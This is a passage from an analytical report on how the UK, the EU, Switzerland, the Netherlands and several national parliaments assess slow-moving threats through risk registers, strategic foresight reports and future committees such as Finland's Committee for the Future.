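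That last conclusion is useful, and nobody could have drawn it from a matrix. But the number of arrows is a poor guide to how serious a risk is, because a weak connection counts as much as a strong one and the total depends on how many entries cover each subject. Animal diseases, foodborne diseases and plant pests have separate entries, for example, so something that harms farming in general can get three arrows instead of the one it would get if they shared an entry.

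### What the separation gained and lost

The main gain is that officials no longer have to invent an event to write about a slow threat. They can report a trend, describe several ways it might continue and admit that they don't know which is most likely. Readers of the old entries might have taken a likelihood score for modern slavery as seriously as one for river flooding, although the slavery score depended on someone's choice of threshold.

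The most obvious loss is ranking, because the analysis doesn't compare the severity of the 26 risks. A minister with money to deal with three of them gets little help in choosing which. Officials could compare the risks without likelihoods by asking how much harm each does now, how fast that harm is growing and how much of it existing policy would prevent. The answers would be rough, like many of the numbers already in the register.

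Responsibility for chronic risks is also less clear. The register's method includes naming a lead department, but none of the three steps in the method for chronic risks assigns a risk to anyone. The UK Government calls for coordination across departments and notes that the measures it lists may not be current policy. Some chronic risks do have owners elsewhere. Antimicrobial resistance has a five-year national action plan, and ministries already deal with climate change and organised crime. Risks that no ministry regards as its own are the most likely to be neglected.

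The third weakness is infrequent updating. The government describes the analysis as a "snapshot in time" and plans a new one before the end of the current Parliament, which could last until the summer of 2029. By contrast, departments update the acute risks in the classified assessment on a rolling basis, and the public register has had two new editions since the start of 2025. Slow threats need regular updates too, because people notice gradual change by measuring the same thing at regular intervals. Two snapshots four years apart would give them only two measurements.

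The government has connected the two systems in one way. According to the Cabinet Office, departments must now provide evidence of how chronic risks contribute to acute ones whenever they update the register. The department responsible for the pandemic scenario, for instance, would have to consider that more patients will die of secondary bacterial infections if antibiotics no longer work. This gives a department with clear responsibility a reason to think about antibiotic resistance at every update.

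However, it counts a slow threat only to the extent that it makes a sudden one worse. Most of the 7,600 yearly deaths from resistance happen without a pandemic, so they don't affect any score. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) takes a similar approach. It covers infectious diseases and other acute health emergencies over five years, and the agency calls resistance a key driver of how several of those risks will turn out. The 2026 national register has a comparable gap in its new entry on disruption to the criminal justice system. The Cabinet Office added the entry because such disruption could suddenly strain essential services, so courts that slowed slightly every year would probably not qualify.

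The loss of nature has received more attention than most chronic risks. The Cabinet Office reports that the government published a separate assessment of how collapsing ecosystems could threaten national security, then commissioned three years of research into indicators and early warning systems. These are roughly the tools that the method for assessing chronic risks lacks, although so far they are only being researched.

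The British reform addresses the gap that Boin and Lodge described between risk managers and crisis managers, but mainly through a document rather than the new organisation they wanted.

### Swiss frequencies and Dutch scenarios

Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection, by contrast, expresses the likelihood of accidents and natural disasters as a frequency, such as once in 100 years, and rates deliberate attacks by how plausible they are. A frequency avoids the difficulty with the dam, because "once in 100 years" means the same thing whether the reader is planning for five years or 25. It also avoids treating a two-year chance of an attack and a five-year chance of a flood as directly comparable. But a single frequency implies that the danger is stable, so it is no better than the British bands at showing that a threat is growing. It also still works only for threats that involve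 an event that can be counted.

In the Netherlands, a network of research institutes and agencies assesses national risks. Like their British counterparts, its analysts write scenarios and rate their likelihood over five years. For slow threats, the most important difference is that the Dutch impact ratings include damage to social and political stability and to the democratic system, which none of the seven British categories directly covers. A Dutch analyst could therefore record the harm in a scenario where public institutions gradually lost their authority. The analyst would still have to decide how far the decline must go within five years to count as having happened, the same arbitrary choice that British officials faced with modern slavery.

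Both countries thus improve one half of the matrix. They still need an event to assess, however, and it is hard to see how any method based on likelihood could avoid this. The British decision to assess slow threats separately therefore seems right, even though the method for doing so is unfinished.

### Critics of the register

A House of Lords committee, in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), criticised British risk assessment as centralised and opaque and argued that poor preparation had left the country vulnerable. The government responded partly by changing the register, and drew on the committee's inquiry when it reviewed the method. The Cabinet Office claims the 2023 edition declassified more information than ever before.

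The register is still partly opaque. It groups its most sensitive risks and shows only each group's average score, which can hide one very serious scenario among milder ones. The Chronic Risks Analysis lists end-to-end encryption among its 26 risks but has no entry for it, because its implications are still under review. The government has good reasons to hide the details of possible attacks, but it is harder to see why a long-term trend in a widely used technology needs similar treatment. Keeping an assessment secret also prevents outside experts from correcting it.

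The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the method for the government in 2021, recommended exploring a range of scenarios for each risk. Relying on a single scenario had already caused problems. Before 2023, the pandemic scenario was an influenza-like illness, on the assumption that a plan for influenza would largely work for other respiratory diseases. Covid-19 was caused by a coronavirus, and the Covid-19 Inquiry later examined the consequences of that assumption.

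The government accepted the point but has been slow to act on it. It made the pandemic scenario more general, and in 2025 the Cabinet Office promised to use multiple, varied scenarios when assessing impacts. In July 2026, officials were still considering this as part of another review of the method, with changes to follow from 2027. A single scenario keeps the matrix readable and spares departments from assessing 95 risks several times over. But when a threat's speed is unknown, planners mostly need to know how the scenarios differ, because resistance that spreads over five years calls for different preparations from resistance that spreads over 30.

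In *National risk registers* (2012), Jonas Hagmann and Myriam Dunn Cavelty argued that registers lend scientific authority to judgements about danger that are really political, and that listing so many dangers side by side encourages a permanent feeling of insecurity.

The scales in the British register support the first part of the argument. A disaster that kills 1,001 people gets the highest score for fatalities, and one that costs £20 billion gets the highest for economic damage. Data cannot show that these two outcomes belong at the same level. Someone had to make that judgement, and readers may forget this when they see the result as a dot on a matrix.

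Defenders can answer that every government has to compare unlike dangers, and that a published scale at least lets people see how it did so. Pat McFadden, then the minister responsible for resilience, argued similarly in his foreword to the 2025 register that greater transparency allows people to scrutinise the government's assessments and challenge it to act differently. This is a good defence of publishing the scores, but only if readers know that the scales contain value judgements.

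The Chronic Risks Analysis is less open to the charge of false science because it doesn't give its 26 risks a likelihood or a level of harm. But ministers still have to choose which risks to spend money on. Without a published ranking, people outside government will find it harder to see how ministers chose, or to notice when a listed risk gets no attention.

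## Bringing foresight into European Union policy-making

The European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes the EU's best-known foresight reports and proposes nearly all of its legislation. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, can then amend proposals before passing or rejecting them. The Commission's foresight staff therefore work in the same institution as the officials who write the proposals, which ought to help their assessments reach someone with authority. But they also work for the commissioners whose policies they might need to question.

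### Who does what

The Commission adopted its first Strategic Foresight Report in September 2020. According to EU Reporter's *Commission unveils its first Strategic Foresight Report*, the Commission wanted foresight to inform major policy initiatives and help it design "future-proof" laws. Damen (2025) notes in *Strategic Foresight Report 2025*, written for the Parliament's research service, that the Commission has published a report every year since 2020 except 2024, when the EU held elections. Each report has a theme, which in 2022 was how the shifts to clean energy and digital technology affect each other.

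The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, contributes to these reports and does foresight studies on narrower subjects. A recent one looks at disasters in 2040. According to The Brussels Times' *EU warned on disaster resilience gaps as 2040 risks could overwhelm systems*, the researchers identified 12 capabilities that would help in many kinds of disaster, such as early warning and keeping essential services running, instead of working through hazards one by one. They also identified 12 emerging technologies. Unlike the British register, a study like this doesn't need a likelihood for every event, but it is still about disasters rather than slow threats.

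National governments take part through the EU-wide Foresight Network. Each government names a "minister for the future", and these ministers meet informally while senior officials do the regular work. They can compare findings and discuss priorities, but they can't pass EU laws there. The EU's specialised agencies, which cover areas such as medicines and food safety, have their own foresight network.

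The European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS) connects the EU institutions. Its members scan the horizon together, hold a yearly conference and publish a report on global trends every five years, before each new political cycle. The Parliament's research service also analyses long-term trends for MEPs. The Council secretariat's Analysis and Research Team published its fifth annual *Forward Look* in January 2026. According to *ΕΕ 2026* (2026), from the Greek news site sofokleous10.gr, the team described a world of transactional geopolitics and permanent hybrid threats, in which other powers increasingly push Europe aside.

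### What the 2025 report contains

The European Commission's *2025 Strategic Foresight Report* (2025), subtitled "Resilience 2.0", argues that the EU should anticipate crises instead of reacting to each one as it comes. Its vision for 2040 is an EU that is secure, democratic and a good place to live. The report reviews growing global insecurity, the erosion of international rules, and damage to the climate and nature. It also sets out four challenges for the EU itself: competing economically while depending less on foreign suppliers, using new technology while controlling its risks, protecting people's well-being, and defending democracy.

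Several of the trends in the report are slow threats. By 2040 the EU is likely to have 17 million fewer people of working age than in 2023. Three American companies control about 70% of the EU's cloud infrastructure. Extreme weather cost the EU €738 billion between 1980 and 2023, with 22% of that in the last three years. Losses averaged about €54 billion a year from 2021 to 2023, nearly four times the average of about €14 billion a year over the previous 41 years. A few bad floods can distort a three-year average, but an increase this large still deserves attention.

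The report does not mention antibiotic resistance, which kills people every day, although its passage on health covers loneliness, mental illness, chronic disease and staff shortages. A themed report of under 20 pages can't cover everything, and other EU bodies work on resistance, but a policymaker who relied on this report to learn about slow threats would miss this one.

The Commission recommends action in eight areas: the EU's role in the world, security, technology, the economy, well-being, education, democracy and fairness between generations. The Star's *Global order fracturing, status quo unlikely to return, EU warns* (2025) criticises the Commission for naming many problems and offering few solutions beyond a general call for better policies. This is slightly unfair, since a few proposals are specific. For instance, the Commission wants officials to use a set of well-being indicators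 when they evaluate policies, and wants to shift taxes from labour to activities that harm others. But the eight areas contain no deadlines or budgets, and most of the recommendations address "the EU" or "the EU and its Member States", so no particular body is responsible if nothing happens.

The passages on artificial intelligence have the same weakness. The Commission calls for urgent reflection on various scenarios for AI, "including the extremes", but doesn't work out any of them. It also calls for a systematic assessment of how the most advanced models could be misused, malfunction or pursue the wrong goals, which is largely a job for its own AI Office. It even lists superintelligence among the controversial technologies that call for precaution.

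The way the Commission prepared the report helps explain this. The Commission relied mainly on its own recent strategies and the three reports behind them, by Enrico Letta on the single market, Mario Draghi on competitiveness and Sauli Niinistö on preparedness. It also used the earlier foresight reports, a public call for evidence and staff discussions, and it consulted the EU institutions, the agencies, think tanks and national governments. The report cites 25 possible disruptions collected by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but doesn't build scenarios from them.

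The Commission calls the 2025 report "transitional" and promises a fuller process from 2026, including alternative scenarios. The 2025 report describes only the future the Commission would like, so it is closer to an ordinary review of trends than to strategic foresight.

### Following one finding towards a law

The report also describes four early signals from the ESPAS horizon scan. One, still a weak signal, concerns neural data, which some wearable devices can record from the nervous system. Political campaigners might combine such data with AI to work out what motivates each voter and influence their behaviour. The Commission notes that people may need new privacy rights to prevent this.

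Three of the four signals reappear in the areas for action: competition for critical raw materials, solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight back into space to cool the planet) and deep-sea exploration. The scanners identified the fourth signal, neural data, and the Commission published it, but no recommendation followed, even in the same document.

If the Commission had recommended a law, the next stage would have been its work programme, the yearly list of new initiatives. The Commission president announces priorities in a speech to the Parliament in September, and the Commission usually adopts the list in October. The Commission can leave out a foresight finding without explaining why.

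A department would then start on the proposal. Under the Commission's guidelines, officials normally write an impact assessment when a law is likely to have significant effects and there is a real choice between options. They describe the problem, estimate how it would develop without a new law, and compare the options. Foresight would be most useful here, because the best option may depend on how widely the devices spread. A rule that companies must ask for consent might be enough if only a few enthusiasts wear them, but consent would mean little if most employers came to require them, since a worker who refused could lose the job.

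The Commission's handbook for officials includes guidance on using foresight in impact assessments, but officials can write an assessment without using foresight. A Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks the assessment's quality and could object to a poor account of how the problem will develop, though this is different from requiring several scenarios. The Commission can also skip the assessment for proposals it considers urgent.

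Finally, the commissioners adopt the proposal together and send it to the Parliament and the Council. Both have their own foresight staff, but legislators do not have to follow their advice. The two institutions can also ask the Commission for a proposal. If the Commission refuses, it must give its reasons, but it has no such duty when it disregards its own foresight reports.

### Too close to existing policy

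The strongest official criticism of the Commission's 2025 report comes from the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, workers and civil society groups. The Committee adopted its opinion, *Strategic Foresight Report 2025* (2026), in March 2026 by 184 votes to none, with three abstentions. It welcomes the report but finds it "too close to existing political trajectories". In the Committee's view, the Commission mostly projects existing trends and argues for its current priorities, so it is likely to miss sudden changes.

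The Committee wants a small set of very different scenarios, for example one optimistic, one pessimistic and one highly disruptive. The Commission would then test each proposed action against the bad scenarios and publish the results. It would also explain how it identified and challenged its own assumptions, so that outsiders could check the work. The Committee also asks for a foresight exercise on the EU's own administration, including whether it could cope with AI taking on regulatory and executive functions. This request comes closer than anything else in the exchange to addressing the problem of officials gradually losing oversight of AI.

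The criticism seems right. The list of sources is nearly enough to show this, since a report built mainly on the Commission's recent strategies was always likely to endorse them. Its recommendations include simplifying rules for business and completing the Savings and Investments Union, a plan to channel household savings into European companies. Both were already Commission policy. Damen says the reports are meant to examine the future as well as current EU priorities. In 2025 the current priorities appear to have dominated.

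There is also a structural reason, which better methods won't remove. The commissioners adopt the report together, and none of them has much incentive to sign a text that describes their own policy as a mistake. Their approval gives the report a standing that an independent unit's paper would lack, but it also means that staff have to write something every commissioner can approve.

The Committee also has its own interests. It claims to be "uniquely placed" to detect weak signals but offers no evidence of having detected any, and it asks for a permanent channel for sending its views to the Commission. Many of its other requests are ones its members often make, such as more attention to small and family businesses. It also asks for the Savings and Investments Union, which is already part of current policy, even though it wants foresight to move further from current policy. None of this weakens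 the point about scenarios, but it suggests that opening the process to more organisations wouldn't automatically make the reports less conventional.

The Commission answered in a follow-up document, *Strategic Foresight Report 2025* (2026). On scenarios, it repeats the promise for 2026. On the permanent channel, it lists the consultations it already holds and an existing cooperation agreement with the Committee. On measurement, it mentions its work on well-being indicators and a planned Intergenerational Fairness Index, which would track inequalities in opportunity within and between generations. It gives a single response to six recommendations, on subjects from capital markets to the environment, saying that it "takes note" of them. It doesn't answer the requests to document its methods or to examine its own administration.

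It does make one sensible suggestion, that the Committee's future opinions should also cover the next report. The opinion arrived six months after the Commission published the text it criticised, far too late to change it.

### The 2026 report

The promised scenarios depend on the 2026 report, which is about the future of the EU in a changing world. *Strategisk fremsynsrapport 2026 for EUs politikkutvikling*, on the Norwegian site Europalov, reproduces the Commission's call for evidence. In the call, which ran for six weeks from 11 December 2025, the Commission asked how the EU can shape its long-term role in the world. The Commission also held round tables in Brussels. According to Malmö University's *The future of the EU, our species, and an AI overload*, the political scientist Michael Strange told other participants that the EU needed to discuss again what it is for.

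The report was due in September 2026, alongside the president's annual speech, but it had not appeared by 26 October, according to *Еврокомиссия отложила публикацию доклада о будущем Евросоюза* (2026). This article in the Russian newspaper Взгляд cites the state news agency RIA Novosti, which cites Politico. The Commission reportedly set no new date, though a spokesperson expected publication within months. Officials reportedly blamed bureaucratic delays and a shift towards more important documents, and it was unclear whether the commissioners would formally adopt the report.

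If the account is accurate, it weakens the case for foresight as a remedy for slow threats. A report about the long term can nearly always wait another month, so anything with a deadline takes priority. But if the report comes out after the speech and the October work programme, it can influence them only through drafts that officials have already seen. Dropping formal adoption would have a more ambiguous effect, because the staff could write more freely but other departments would have even less reason to read the result.

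Because every step is optional, the president's interests may matter as much as the procedure. After the first year of Ursula von der Leyen's second term, Maurice (2025), of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, judged that she appeared more interested in geopolitics and party politics than in "designing future-oriented policies". He points out that she retreated from earlier priorities, including climate. This is one analyst's view of her leadership, not a study of foresight.

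### A risk assessment for the whole EU

In the Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief promised a comprehensive assessment of risks and threats across the EU. It is unclear how far that work has got. The European Union Institute for Security Studies' *Not just an addendum* (2026) finds that Europe has become better prepared but its efforts "remain fragmented", and proposes a common planning capability to coordinate them.

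According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, in *Comisia Europeană înființează grupul „preparEU”* (2026), the Commission president announced another group in September 2026, an advisory group called preparEU made up of scientists and experts in civil protection and crisis management. Its first meeting was due in early November, and it has until spring 2027 to make recommendations. The group will examine floods, wildfires, technological accidents and failures of critical infrastructure, almost all of which are acute risks, and what equipment and cooperation countries need to deal with them.

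If an EU-wide assessment rates every danger by likelihood and impact, it will have the British problem of describing slow harm as an event, and will also have to reconcile 27 national views of what counts as serious. The Commission writes in its 2025 foresight report that preparedness requires scanning beyond immediate threats, including scenarios that are hard to imagine. The Committee's proposal is more practical. Each time the Commission plans preparedness spending, it would test that spending against the long-term opportunities and risks identified through foresight. Spending plans have fixed dates and someone has to sign them, so slow threats would at least come up regularly before people who can act.

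### Has any of it changed a law?

In the 2025 report, the Commission states that foresight insights "are embedded" in its policymaking, but in the conclusion it promises to ensure that foresight tools "are fully integrated into policymaking" during the current term. These statements are somewhat inconsistent, and the promise sounds much like the one from 2020. The report gives no example of a law that foresight changed and doesn't say what became of the findings from 2020 to 2023.

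One of its recommendations was soon carried out. In September 2025 the Commission called for a framework on fairness between generations, and in 2026 it adopted a Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness, which includes the planned index. But von der Leyen had already asked for such a strategy in 2024, when she gave the commissioner Glenn Micallef his portfolio. The foresight report recommended something the Commission was going to do anyway, so the strategy's adoption is very weak evidence of the report's influence.

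The more closely a report follows current policy, the more of its recommendations will seem to succeed. A better test is whether a finding changed existing plans that it conflicted with, and the 2025 report contains few findings that might pass. The well-being indicators could eventually do so. In 2025 the Commission declared them mature enough to use in policy evaluation and investment decisions, but in its reply to the Committee it says only that they "can be used" to monitor progress.

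The specialised studies are more convincing examples of foresight influencing policy. When the Commission proposed the Critical Raw Materials Act in 2023, to secure supplies of materials such as lithium and rare earths, it drew on a Joint Research Centre foresight study of how much of them European industries would need. The drafters needed these estimates, and the study was ready in time. It is unclear whether the law would have been different without the study.

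That study also had advantages that most work on slow threats lacks. Researchers could express future demand in tonnes, identifiable industries would suffer from a shortage, and supply problems during the pandemic and the war in Ukraine had already got ministers' attention. A Commission official who wanted a law on neural data would have none of these advantages.

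## Keeping long-term threats before parliament

Members of parliament are better placed than the European Commission's foresight staff to challenge current policy, because questioning the government is part of their job. About ten national parliaments have set up a committee or office to study long-term problems. The oldest, Finland's Committee for the Future, dates from 1993. The researchers who have studied it most closely found little sign that it changes laws directly, though foreign observers often admire it.

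### Why parliaments want their own foresight

One reason is that members who want to be re-elected concentrate on what voters care about now. In a study of debates in Australia, Canada, Ireland and the UK, researchers sorted sentences by whether they concerned the past, the present or the future. According to PoliticsHome, 64% of the sentences spoken in the House of Commons since the 1940s were about the present, leaving just over a third for the past and the future together. This doesn't prove short-sightedness, since a member who complains about hospital infections today may also be worrying about the next decade.

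The other reason is that parliaments organise their scrutiny around ministries. Koskimaa and Raunio (2023) point out in *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures* that a single ministry drafts most laws and a single committee takes the lead in examining them. On antibiotic resistance, for example, a health committee might discuss hospital budgets, an agriculture committee the rules for livestock, and an economic committee the state of the drug industry. None would have much reason to consider all three together.

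Most countries leave foresight to the government. But few elected politicians become ministers, and the others may feel little attachment to long-term plans written by government experts. New governments can also abandon their predecessors' work. An interviewee in *Political Institutions and Long-Term Policymaking* (Koskimaa and Raunio, 2024) said that new governments have usually done so in Sweden, where the government runs foresight alone.

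### How Finland got its committee

Two members of parliament with backgrounds at the Helsinki University of Technology campaigned for the Finnish committee. Martti Tiuri, a professor elected in 1983, thought that members were too busy to keep up with science. Eero Paloheimo, a radical ecologist elected in 1987, had entered parliament mainly to fight short-termism. Between 1987 and 1992, Paloheimo persuaded 167 of the 200 members to sign a motion for a parliamentary future unit, a record number of signatures for a private member's motion.

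Senior officials and politicians resisted, arguing that existing committees could look ahead themselves and that a committee dealing with every subject would interfere with the others. But the collapse of the Soviet Union had just wiped out much of Finland's export trade, and the country was in its worst recession. The shock made more politicians willing to think about the long term.

Paloheimo wanted the constitution to require every government to report on long-term challenges. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee advised against it, and parliament passed the requirement as a resolution instead. The government produced its first report in 1993, and parliament appointed a temporary committee to answer it. In December 1999 the Constitutional Law Committee voted 13 to 4 against making the Committee for the Future permanent. The full parliament overruled it by 96 votes to 73 (Koskimaa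 and Raunio, 2020, *Encouraging a longer time horizon*).

The founders built the committee around a government report because such reports never led to a vote of confidence and did not belong to any other committee. This made the committee acceptable to its rivals but left it with very little influence over legislation.

The committee has 17 members, the normal number, and the parties share the seats in proportion to their strength. It has four clerks and about €70,000 a year for research. The Parliament of Finland's page *Committee for the Future* names the Prime Minister as the committee's counterpart in government. Other committees spend most of their time on bills, but this one doesn't process bills or scrutinise the budget. It sent other committees 82 formal statements between 2000 and 2018, only one of which was about legislation.

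Instead, members spend most of their time on projects they choose themselves. They published 76 reports in the same period, on subjects from gene technology to local democracy, and more than a third were well over 100 pages long. A 2025 report examines humanoid robots up to the 2040s. The future committee holds open seminars and its discussions are more academic than party-political, whereas ordinary Finnish committees meet in private and expect members to follow the party line.

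This freedom creates a dilemma over which topics to choose. If the committee takes up immigration or climate policy, members may divide into government and opposition as they do elsewhere. If it avoids them, it can stay friendly but may become irrelevant. Slow threats are often contentious because somebody profits from the cause, as the Dutch state did from Groningen's gas. A committee that valued harmony too much would tend to avoid these threats.

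### One report from start to finish

Juha Sipilä's government (2015–2019) wrote its report on the future of work. The Prime Minister chooses the theme, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* published by EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology assessment offices. The committee can try to influence the choice, for example through its reply to the previous government's report. The Prime Minister's Office then directs the drafting and holds regional forums on the subject with parliament.

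Meanwhile, the newly elected committee usually spends more than six months hearing experts and planning its own projects. It already has some idea of the government's theme, so it often chooses projects that will help it respond to it.

A government usually delivers its report around the middle of its term. Sipilä's government delivered one part in 2017 and another in 2018. The committee then calls dozens of experts, and hears more academics and fewer interest groups than other committees do. It writes a reply about as long as the report, and can add subjects the government left out. In its 2017 reply on work, the committee asked the government to give ministries a larger part in preparing its future reports.

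The committee can also put resolutions in its reply. Once the full parliament approves them, they become general instructions to the government, which must report each year on what it has done about them. They stay in force across elections until the committee removes them. *Skýrsla framtíðarnefndar fyrir árin 2022 og 2023* (2024), a report by the future committee of Iceland's parliament, says the Finnish committee's chairman described such resolutions as binding when Icelandic members of parliament visited in March 2022. Koskimaa and Raunio concluded that the resolutions work at best as general guidelines. Many are abstract and concern several ministries, so it is hard to tell whether anyone has carried them out.

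The committee seems to have got what it asked for in 2017. The Icelandic visitors learned that all the ministries now prepare scenarios together for the first part of the report. The committee comments on the scenarios, and the government considers those comments when writing the second part, which sets out issues and measures for each ministry. But the Prime Minister's Office had already been bringing the ministries' foresight work together during the 2010s, so the change might have happened without the request.

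The committee usually finishes its reply at the very end of the parliamentary term, when members have more urgent business and little time to debate a long document. Dividing the report in two helps, because the committee can comment while the government still has time to respond.

The standing resolution is probably the most valuable part of this procedure for a slow threat. If the Finnish parliament passed a resolution on antibiotic resistance, the government would have to report on it every year, even after horizon scanners had dropped the subject because it was no longer new. Parliament would still have to word the resolution precisely enough for members to notice an answer that lacked substance.

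### Different designs elsewhere

Few parliaments have followed Finland. To find those that had, Koskimaa and Raunio emailed all 192 national parliaments in 2020. Only 16% replied, so they also checked every parliament's website. They found eight committees and two research centres, most of them less than ten years old. Their related study, *Expanding anticipatory governance to legislatures* (2024), attributes the spread to Finland's example, informal networks of enthusiasts and, above all, individual members of parliament. The need for a persistent advocate in each parliament may help explain why the idea has spread slowly.

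*Proactive parliaments* (2025), a case study by the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), a worldwide association of parliaments, stresses how much the committees differ in their roles and effects. Five of the bodies show the main choices:

| Country | Body | Started | Main work | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Committee of 17 members | 1993, permanent since 2000 | Answers the government's report and runs its own projects | Operating in 2026 |
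| Chile | Senate committee of 5 members | 2012 | Holds hearings and a yearly public congress | Operating at the start of 2024 |
| Estonia | Expert office attached to parliament | 2017 | Writes studies and scenarios | Operating in 2025 |
| Lithuania | Committee of 19 members | 2020 | Makes proposals and helps write a national strategy for 2050 | Operating at the start of 2024 |
| Iceland | Temporary committee of 11 members | 2021 | Writes scenarios and holds seminars | Authorised until the end of 2025 |

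Estonia chose an expert office, the Foresight Centre, rather than a committee. The government had wanted to run a foresight institute itself, but a few members of parliament won enough support to place it in parliament. According to IPU (2025), a law guarantees the centre's independence. A council of five experts approves its plans and checks its spending and studies. Committees, parties, businesses and research organisations can suggest topics.

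An expert office can do more thorough research than 17 politicians with other duties, and its staff don't lose their jobs in elections. The difficulty is getting politicians to read the results. The Centre deals with this by giving each study a steering group that includes members of parliament and meets four or five times a year. About a third of Estonia's members take part, but only around a tenth show an active interest in the Centre's work. South Korea has a similar institute, partly because members of parliament and the finance ministry blocked a committee.

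Iceland shows the drawbacks of a temporary body. In 2018 the Prime Minister appointed 11 members of parliament to a future committee in her office, because parliament couldn't host one without a change in the law. The committee moved to parliament after the 2021 election, under a temporary provision. Every party has a seat, and the government and opposition take turns chairing it for a year at a time. This keeps the government from controlling the committee, but gives each chair little time to pursue anything.

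The committee was also short of money. Althingi officials explained in a memo on its future that its funding covered one specialist and fixed costs, with little left for outside experts. It would need more money to work as the Finnish committee does. It nevertheless commissioned scenarios on the shift to a green economy up to 2040. The committee doesn't handle bills. Its first chair had to write to the Prime Minister to suggest the kind of regular exchange with the government that Finland already had.

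After the November 2024 election, Althingi renewed the committee only until 31 December 2025 through an amending law, *Lög um breytingu á lögum* (2024), so keeping it beyond that date required another decision. A temporary committee lets parliament test the idea at little expense and is easier to get past opponents. But a body that watches threats over decades can hardly do its job if it has to seek renewal every year or two. Argentina's Senate created a future commission in 2019 to study the future of work over the next 10 to 20 years. It closed within months, when the government changed, without publishing its report.

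The hardest choice is whether such a body should review bills. Doing so would let members challenge a harmful law before it passed, but established committees protect their authority. Germany's parliament twice rejected a full committee for the future because existing committees feared a "supercommittee" that could overrule them.

Koskimaa and Raunio conclude that these bodies must give up influence to survive. They argue that weak ones last because they threaten nobody, while Israel and Hungary gave commissioners for future generations the power to delay laws and soon abolished or weakened the posts. The argument is plausible, but the evidence is thin, covering ten bodies that survived and three that failed, with roughly one interview per surviving body. Two of the failures were individual commissioners rather than committees. The third, Argentina's commission, had only an advisory role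 and still disappeared, so weakness alone doesn't guarantee survival.

Chile's experience suggests that a committee can have some influence and still last. Its Senate committee prompted the creation of a science ministry in 2018. According to the United Nations University, several subjects the committee worked on, including brain data, have also entered legislation, while the European Commission made no recommendation on such data. The committee's task may have been easier because its remit includes science and technology, so it could take up brain data without intruding on another committee's work. A slow threat that spans health, farming and trade would be harder to handle.

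### What members and ministries do with the reports

Most of the evidence on influence concerns Finland and comes from interviews. For their 2020 study, Koskimaa and Raunio interviewed four chairs and two members of the committee, past and present, along with seven senior parliamentary officials and one from the Prime Minister's Office. They also counted the committee's publications, statements and other activities over time. Their 2024 article draws on 18 interviews conducted between 2019 and 2021.

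Committee members said they joined to learn, not to exercise power. Some carried what they had learned into other committees, so a member who had studied environmental damage might raise it when discussing the budget. The committee's reports attracted little attention in parliament. Few members of parliament had time to read them, and those who did found them hard to connect to the bill they were considering.

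Ministries seem to be a better audience. Several interviewees believed officials read the reports, and one argued that this matters more than publicity because ministries prepare the policies. Interviewees also named reports on welfare reform, digital education and population change whose ideas later appeared in government programmes. These programmes, which the coalition parties negotiate after an election, largely determine what a Finnish government does. But interviewees remembered very good reports that had no effect, or none for several years.

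The evidence on ministries is limited because nearly everyone interviewed worked in parliament, sat on the committee or came from the Prime Minister's Office, the committee's partner in government. They may well know who reads the reports, but they also have reason to think well of the committee. Interviews with officials in the health or agriculture ministry would be more convincing, especially if those officials could point to a draft that a report had changed. Koskimaa and Raunio themselves describe the committee's direct effect on policy as "selective at best".

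*A More Future-Oriented Legislature?* (Hanretty and Koskimaa, 2025) measures changes in members' behaviour using speeches in the full parliament rather than members' memories. It compares the same people before, during and after their time on the committee. Members devoted about one more sentence in every 300 to the future.

The comparison is good because it allows for the possibility that people who already cared about the future were more likely to join. The effect is statistically significant but small. Some of the extra sentences may come from debates on the committee's own reports, where members would naturally talk about the future. Speeches are also several steps removed from changes in the law.

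### A school for ministers or a harmless sideshow

Supporters of the committee argue that its influence comes later, when its members reach higher office. Four of the six prime ministers appointed between 2000 and the 2020 study had served on it. Jyrki Katainen, who chaired it from 2003 to 2007 and became Prime Minister in 2011, said his time there "left a powerful mark on me" and affected his priorities. Sipilä, a member before he became Prime Minister in 2015, began policies on themes he had worked on in the committee.

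Four of the six prime ministers had been members, which is more than chance would explain. With 17 seats among 200 members of parliament, someone picked at random has an 8.5% chance of serving in any one term and about a 23% chance of serving at least once in three terms, so one or two of the six would be expected. But parties assign the seats, and members can ask for the committees they prefer. An ambitious politician interested in strategy might therefore choose this one and later become Prime Minister without having learned anything from it.

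The other argument for the committee is that it obliges governments to think about the long term and publish the result. Each new government has to write a report, whatever it thought of the previous report. The practice has spread to Finnish ministries, which now publish their own reviews of future problems before each election to influence the negotiations that follow. Koskimaa and Raunio doubt that Finland's foresight system would have become so well established without the committee, though they acknowledge that the system was already growing independently.

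Critics can answer that a government may write the report, receive the committee's reply and change nothing. The committee can't amend a bill, block spending or make a minister change course. Koskimaa and Raunio themselves suggest that it could be seen as a "harmless sideshow" that survives partly because it is harmless. In *Resources are scant, but with the right tools we can tackle short-termism*, Tynkkynen, an insider, credits the committee with educating a generation of policymakers. But he also reports that some members of parliament regard it as second tier, and asks whether it has a real effect on society.

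One remedy would be for the committee to comment routinely on the long-term effects of bills. Its formal statements rose from under four a year in the 2000s to seven a year between 2016 and 2018, but nearly all of them concerned government reports and budgets rather than bills. Members worry that more of this work would turn it into an ordinary committee. The OECD recommends the gentler change of giving Finnish politicians and officials more occasions to discuss foresight together, particularly when a new government takes over. That could help interested ministers use the committee's work, but others could still ignore it.

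Both views could be partly right, since a committee with no power might still educate a future Prime Minister. Some members ask to join, while parties often appoint others who would rather sit elsewhere. Researchers could use this difference to estimate how much serving on the committee influences members. If reluctant members later pursued more long-term policies than similar colleagues who never served, the most likely explanation would be their time on the committee. If only the volunteers did so, the committee would mostly be attracting people who already favoured such policies.

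Researchers could test the committee's effect on government more directly by studying the resolutions. For every resolution since 2000, they could check whether ministries had already planned the requested action, then read the government's yearly answers and look for a change in a budget, a law or an official's instructions. The committee would have more influence than its formal powers suggest if many resolutions had changed existing plans. If the yearly answers mostly described work already under way, the critics would be right about its effect on policy, even if its members had learned a great deal.

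## Testing whether warnings changed decisions

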